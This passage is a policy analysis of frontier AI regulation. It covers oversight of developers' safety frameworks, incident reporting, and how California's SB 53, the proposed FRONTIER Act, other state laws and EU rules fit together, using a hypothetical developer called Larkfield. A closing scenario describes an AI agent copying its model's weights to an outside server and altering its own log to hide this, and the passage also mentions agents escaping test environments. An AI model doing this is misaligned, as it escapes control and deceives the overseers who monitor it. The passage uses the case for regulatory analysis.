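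Oversight can be stricter for more dangerous systems. Coglianese and Crum suggest more frequent monitoring, more disclosure or even government approval of the firm's plan where a system has a bad record. They also accept a few specific rules alongside the plan, such as requiring chatbots to give a crisis hotline number to users who ask how to harm themselves. They warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions".

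Their argument that AI is too varied for one detailed rulebook works better for AI in general than for frontier developers. No such rulebook could sensibly cover cancer screening, film recommendations and self-driving cars. But a frontier regulator has perhaps a dozen companies to supervise, while the American workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities. With so few companies, the regulator can read every framework closely and argue with the people who wrote it.

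Most of their examples also involve harms that people can observe fairly soon. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible because reviewers know a lot about how cars hit pedestrians. A reviewer of Larkfield's framework would have no comparable record of catastrophes to use.

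Other writers object to giving companies so much of the work. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argues that letting AI companies define their own boundaries would repeat the failure of self-regulation by digital platforms, because the pursuit of profit is likely to outpace any meaningful safeguards. This is a strong objection to voluntary frameworks, but Coglianese and Crum don't propose those. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* raises an objection that is harder for them to accommodate, arguing that owning or controlling an AI system shouldn't determine who helps manage its risks, and that independent bodies with the right expertise should take part too. In the banking and aviation cases, company employees made the crucial judgements, and officials found it very hard to correct them from outside.

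Plan approval suits frontier AI better than it suited food processing because frontier AI has few companies. But approval has to be fast, because Anthropic has issued a new version of its policy about every four months. With a queue like the one in the meat inspection offices, a regulator would be reviewing frameworks that had already been replaced. The regulator could review only material changes, or let them take effect at once and keep the power to reverse them.

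A regulator also needs people who can tell a good plan from a bad one, which the meat inspectors could not do. The EU's evaluation unit is small, but not unreasonably so given how few developers it covers. The harder problem is that nobody, in government or outside it, has much experience of which safeguards prevent AI catastrophes. Coglianese and Lazer observed more generally that where a specific rule is hard to write, good management also tends to be hard to recognise.

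Above all, frontier AI lacks independent data. Researchers caught the German banks by comparing their models' predictions with whether thousands of borrowers repaid or defaulted. Government laboratories could measure the Salmonella in meat. For a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, the regulator mostly has results from tests that the developer usually runs. Government testers could repeat a sample of those tests. They could also look at how a developer treats its own model for evidence similar to the banks' interest rates. For example, if Larkfield rated a model below High but banned its own staff from running it on a connected network, officials would have good reason to ask why.

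Near misses could give regulators some of the feedback that catastrophes can't. An offshore regulator can learn from a gas leak that hurts nobody, and an AI regulator could learn from an agent that gets out of its test environment and does no damage. SB 53's reporting duty leaves out many such events. The losses of control that OpenAI has disclosed would be a useful start to a record like the HSE's, if other developers reported theirs on the same terms. The number of reported incidents would probably rise at first as companies monitored their agents more closely, and companies would soon report less if the regulator punished every increase.

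## How state, federal and European mandates can be layered

A record of near misses is only useful if developers report the same kinds of events in the same way. The governments that now require incident reports haven't agreed on which events count or when a report is due. By 2028 a developer of Larkfield's size will have to follow the rules of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and Congress may add its own. Lawmakers can make such rules fit together in several ways, and each changes what a company gains by doing more than the law requires.

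### Tools for fitting one rule onto another

Under a deemed-compliance rule, a company that meets one requirement counts as having met another. If New York accepted a federal report in place of its own, Larkfield would write one report instead of two. It would also choose the easier requirement and gain nothing by doing more, so the rule is safe only if the substitute is at least as strict as the requirement it replaces.

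A government can recognise another's rules or inspections as equivalent to its own, which settles for every company at once whether meeting one set of requirements satisfies the other. California's SB 813, for example, directs a state agency to accept audits that companies have already undergone for similar requirements. Recognition can reward companies for choosing a demanding audit, because they may be able to use the result in several places. But if California accepted audits from a state with lenient auditors, companies could hire their auditors there to avoid stricter ones.

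A law can also refer to standards that someone else maintains, which keeps it current without a new vote. If Larkfield's safeguards X became part of such a standard, its competitors would have to install them too, and Larkfield would no longer be at a disadvantage for having gone first. However, a standard based on what is already widely accepted can't require newer practices, so companies can keep an expensive practice out of the standard by not adopting it.

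Another option is to set minimum contents for a framework and let companies exceed them. But where the law binds a company to its whole framework, as SB 53 does, a cautious company would put its extra promises in a separate voluntary policy. A legislature could reduce this problem by fining companies only for falling below the minimum and requiring them to disclose when they break a promise that goes beyond it.

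Preemption determines which government's rules apply. States can require more than Congress does under a federal floor, but not under a federal ceiling. California's SB 53 sets a similar ceiling within the state by barring cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A federal ceiling still lets companies do more voluntarily, but it removes one reason to adopt a safety measure early, which is the prospect that a state will soon require it. Under a federal floor, a company that already exceeds federal law has less to change when a state requires more.

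### SB 53's clause on federal incident rules

Under a limited deemed-compliance rule in SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own rules on critical safety incidents. The federal document must set reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to California.

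The designation affects Larkfield only after the company declares to the office that it intends to use the federal route. The state then treats Larkfield as complying with state incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If Larkfield breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. Larkfield can return to the state's rules by withdrawing its declaration, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

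Companies can normally ignore federal guidance, but because guidance documents are included, a developer that opted into designated guidance would be legally bound to follow it. California could then enforce an otherwise voluntary federal standard against that developer.

The clause guards well against companies picking the easiest rule, because a weak federal rule can't qualify. It gives Larkfield no reward for exceeding the federal standard, but a company might accept a stricter deadline to have only one reporting system. The clause covers only incidents, so Larkfield would still owe California its framework, its release reports and its summaries of risk from internal use. It also covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office wouldn't count, even when the European deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days.

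### Attempts to override state law without a statute

California wrote this clause assuming that federal rules might one day be good enough to rely on. The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove state rules before Congress has put anything in their place. In November 2025 the president declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so he could not expect Congress to act quickly.

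Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up a group of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denies states with "onerous" AI rules the money left over from a federal broadband programme after networks are built. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

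Butler is right that an order to federal officials doesn't repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, which is hard when no federal statute covers the subject. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried to supply an argument by proposing a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law.

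The administration has still had some success without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had decided the Justice Department's and xAI's lawsuits. In Utah, the White House wrote to a Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill on frontier AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Other legislators may have had their own reasons to oppose it, so the letter may not be why the bill failed.

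On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress can set such a standard, but the framework itself doesn't bind developers or invalidate state laws.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered frontier safety and dozens of other subjects, including school grants and data centre cooling. Its transparency and incident duties resembled California's and New York's, according to LawAI, a legal think tank.

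The draft was stricter than those laws in one respect. It would have required every large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization to check whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. In return, the draft would have limited state power for three years. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the draft preempted any state or local law specifically targeting the development of AI models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

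On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects, removed its expiry date and added emergency powers. They also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations into tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Because the tiers depend partly on spending, the bill would cover some companies that train expensive models but sell too little to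 meet California's revenue threshold.

As a large developer, Larkfield would have to write, publish and comply with a framework covering nine topics that mostly match California's. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks by regulation within 180 days and review them every year. No state official has comparable power over a framework's contents. If the under secretary required a particular threshold for High cyber capability, the government would be making that decision instead of the company.

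Larkfield would also need an annual audit of whether it had followed its framework. The text closely resembles Illinois's, but it gives auditors access to staff and computer systems as well as records. That access would make it much easier to find out whether X was running on launch day.

In the highest tier, a licensed verification organization would also judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test, which no state law has, is that safeguards must ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Letting a more useful model carry more risk is sensible in principle, but the assessor would have to compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of a disaster, and two honest assessors could reach very different answers.

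At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the under secretary and Larkfield at the same time. Larkfield would have 14 days to describe how it planned to fix any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill does not expressly require companies to make the recommended fixes, but it does require the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An assessor also risks its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In exchange, it gets near-total immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it was careless.

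The incident rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any loss of control over a frontier model or theft of its weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. The July breach of Hugging Face, which was only arguably reportable in California, would therefore have been much easier to classify.

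Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. If Larkfield launched without X in breach of its framework and took 21 days to install it, the maximum would be $21 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. The bill is weaker than California's law on false statements, because its rules apply to specific documents, such as release reports and registration filings, whereas SB 53 covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

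### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This test is fairly loose, because the bill defines the phrase as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, and the harm itself doesn't have to be imminent. A model that could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon might therefore qualify even if nobody was known to be trying. It would be unlikely to qualify under Anthropic's October draft.

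The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. He would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30 days. Courts could hear only constitutional claims until the secretary issued a final order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless he renewed it based on new evidence. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

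Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave no reasons and set no conditions for lifting the restrictions. Under this bill, he would have had to state the basis for the order, describe the danger and specify what would end the restrictions. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the procedure by citing another concern, such as ordinary export control, but a court could reject the order if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Anthropic could still have lost access to its models for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

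### What section 9 would do to state law

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: third-party audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

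The word "new" could mean new since the federal act or merely different from it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant it to reach existing laws. But the clause covers disclosing a framework and does not directly address a duty to follow it. California could argue that its requirement to "comply with" a framework survives even if its requirement to "publish" one does not. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive too.

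On the same reading, a state might still ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It would be strange if Congress stopped states from requiring a safety report but let them prohibit the model. A court might avoid that result by finding that the ban interfered with the federal scheme, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the statute.

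The clause also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the bill's main duties. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years needs a framework in California today. Under the July bill, California could no longer require the company to publish one, and federal law wouldn't require it either. The under secretary couldn't extend the federal requirement to the company, because the bill lets that official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

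### The switch to a floor

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the July bill's sponsors, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

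Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9 into "floor preemption". State laws that protect the public more than the federal act would stand, but it would override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

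As of early December 2026, she has not published the new text. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A floor is hard to reconcile with the single standard that Trump has demanded. Jung argued in June, when Republicans still controlled Congress, that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument.

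### One rulebook or a floor

Supporters of a single national rulebook argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different AI rules in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says the aim is a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warns that states could define AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors made a similar argument in July. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

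CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

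These figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are weak evidence about frontier safety. The laws that matter to Larkfield apply to perhaps a dozen companies, none of them small. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same ten framework topics. Even Utah's failed bill used California's computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. States have so far avoided most of the patchwork by copying each other. The industry's argument would be much stronger if states began to set conflicting technical rules, such as different tests for the same dangerous ability.

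Defenders of a floor can point out that the FRONTIER Act relies heavily on state experiments. Its framework duties follow California's, its audit closely follows Illinois's, and New York already had the 72-hour deadline and developer registration. If Congress had imposed a ceiling in 2025, it would have had far less to copy. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. One signatory, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said of the freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

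Fiefia also partly supported the industry's position. He thinks states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond Utah, so under that division frontier safety is the best candidate for a national rule. Butler's position also allows for a national rule. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way.

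The July bill comes close to meeting Butler's condition, since its duties are mostly as strict as the states' or stricter. The better argument against its ceiling is that nobody knows which safeguards frontier AI will need in 2030. If a small developer found a cheap way to train a very dangerous model, neither the states nor the under secretary could require it to publish a framework until Congress acted. The June draft's ceiling was broader but, unlike the July bill's, would have expired.

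Under a floor, it is hard to decide what "more protective" means. California's incident deadline is longer than the federal one, but its ban on misleading statements is wider. If judges compared whole statutes, they would have to decide whether the wider ban made up for the longer deadline. If they compared one duty at a time, Larkfield would have to follow the strictest version of each. The second method is easier for courts to apply, but it leaves companies less certain about what legislatures will add next year.

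### One release and one incident

In spring 2028, Larkfield is preparing to release a model with High cyber capability and has safeguards X in place. It has signed the EU's code. Current laws remain unchanged, and no federal act has passed.

Larkfield can write one framework for all four jurisdictions. It has to cover the ten topics that the states require, in the detail that New York demands. For the EU, it also needs measurable risk tiers, a safety margin and a section on harmful manipulation. Larkfield can publish a redacted version for the states and send the full text to the AI Office.

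The drawback is that American attorneys general can also hold Larkfield to details it wrote for European officials. The EU requires Larkfield to explain the size of its safety margin for cyberattacks. If that explanation is in its California framework and a team ignores that margin, Larkfield has probably broken SB 53. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a shorter document for the states, which would save no paperwork and give the American public less detail.

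On release day, Larkfield publishes a transparency report for the states and gives the AI Office a Model Report. Both can draw on the same test results, but the Model Report must also include sample outputs and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkfield must already have a current disclosure statement on file in New York. Independent evaluators have tested the model for the EU, while Larkfield's Illinois auditor will later check whether the company followed its framework.

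Three weeks later, staff discover that an agent running on the model has copied the model's weights to a rented server and altered its own log to hide this. California's law covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody has been hurt, so Larkfield doesn't have to report the copying alone. It probably does have to report the altered log, as deception that subverts the developer's monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's and Illinois's laws borrow heavily from California's, so Larkfield should expect to report there too. The EU's code covers the loss of the weights directly.

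New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. The EU allows five days, until Saturday, and California allows 15, until the Tuesday two weeks later. Larkfield's simplest course is to write one factual account by Thursday and send it to all four. It must then send the EU further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If the copied model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have to alert the authorities in California within 24 hours.

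| | What one document can satisfy | What Larkfield must do separately | Where the duties pull apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | One detailed text with the state topics and the EU's risk tiers | Publish a redacted version; send the AI Office the full one | Detail that the EU requires becomes enforceable in the states |
| Change to the framework | One dated text with a justification based on risk | Send it to the AI Office within five business days; publish it within 30 days | California and New York accept a commercial reason; the EU doesn't |
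| Release | One set of test results and one description of safeguards | A public transparency report and a Model Report | The states want publication; the EU wants evidence that companies rarely publish |
| Outside checks | One archive of records for evaluators and auditors | An evaluation of the model for the EU; a yearly compliance audit for Illinois | Passing one doesn't count as passing the other |
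| Incident | One factual account within 72 hours | Filings with each authority; follow-up reports for the EU | An event can be reportable in one place and not in another |
| Risk from internal use | One summary every three months | Confidential filings in California and New York | Larkfield can set a different schedule in California; New York has to accept it |
| Registration | Nothing | A disclosure statement and a fee in New York | No other jurisdiction here requires it |

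None of these differences forces Larkfield to break one law to obey another. It might come closest if the US government had tested the model with classified methods, because Larkfield could not simply forward the results to Brussels. But the code allows redactions that national security law requires, so Larkfield could still comply with both. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the extra filings are only a nuisance.

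Governments lose more from the current arrangement than Larkfield does. California keeps its incident reports confidential, and the authorities may end up with separate files on the same escaped agent. Under the FRONTIER Act, one federal office would receive such reports, state attorneys general could request copies, and Congress would get an anonymised summary every year. If federal law set a ceiling, Larkfield would report the incident only to the federal office and the European authorities. If it set a floor, the federal deadline would presumably replace California's slower one. If California then designated the federal incident rules under SB 53, Larkfield's federal report could also satisfy its duty to the state.
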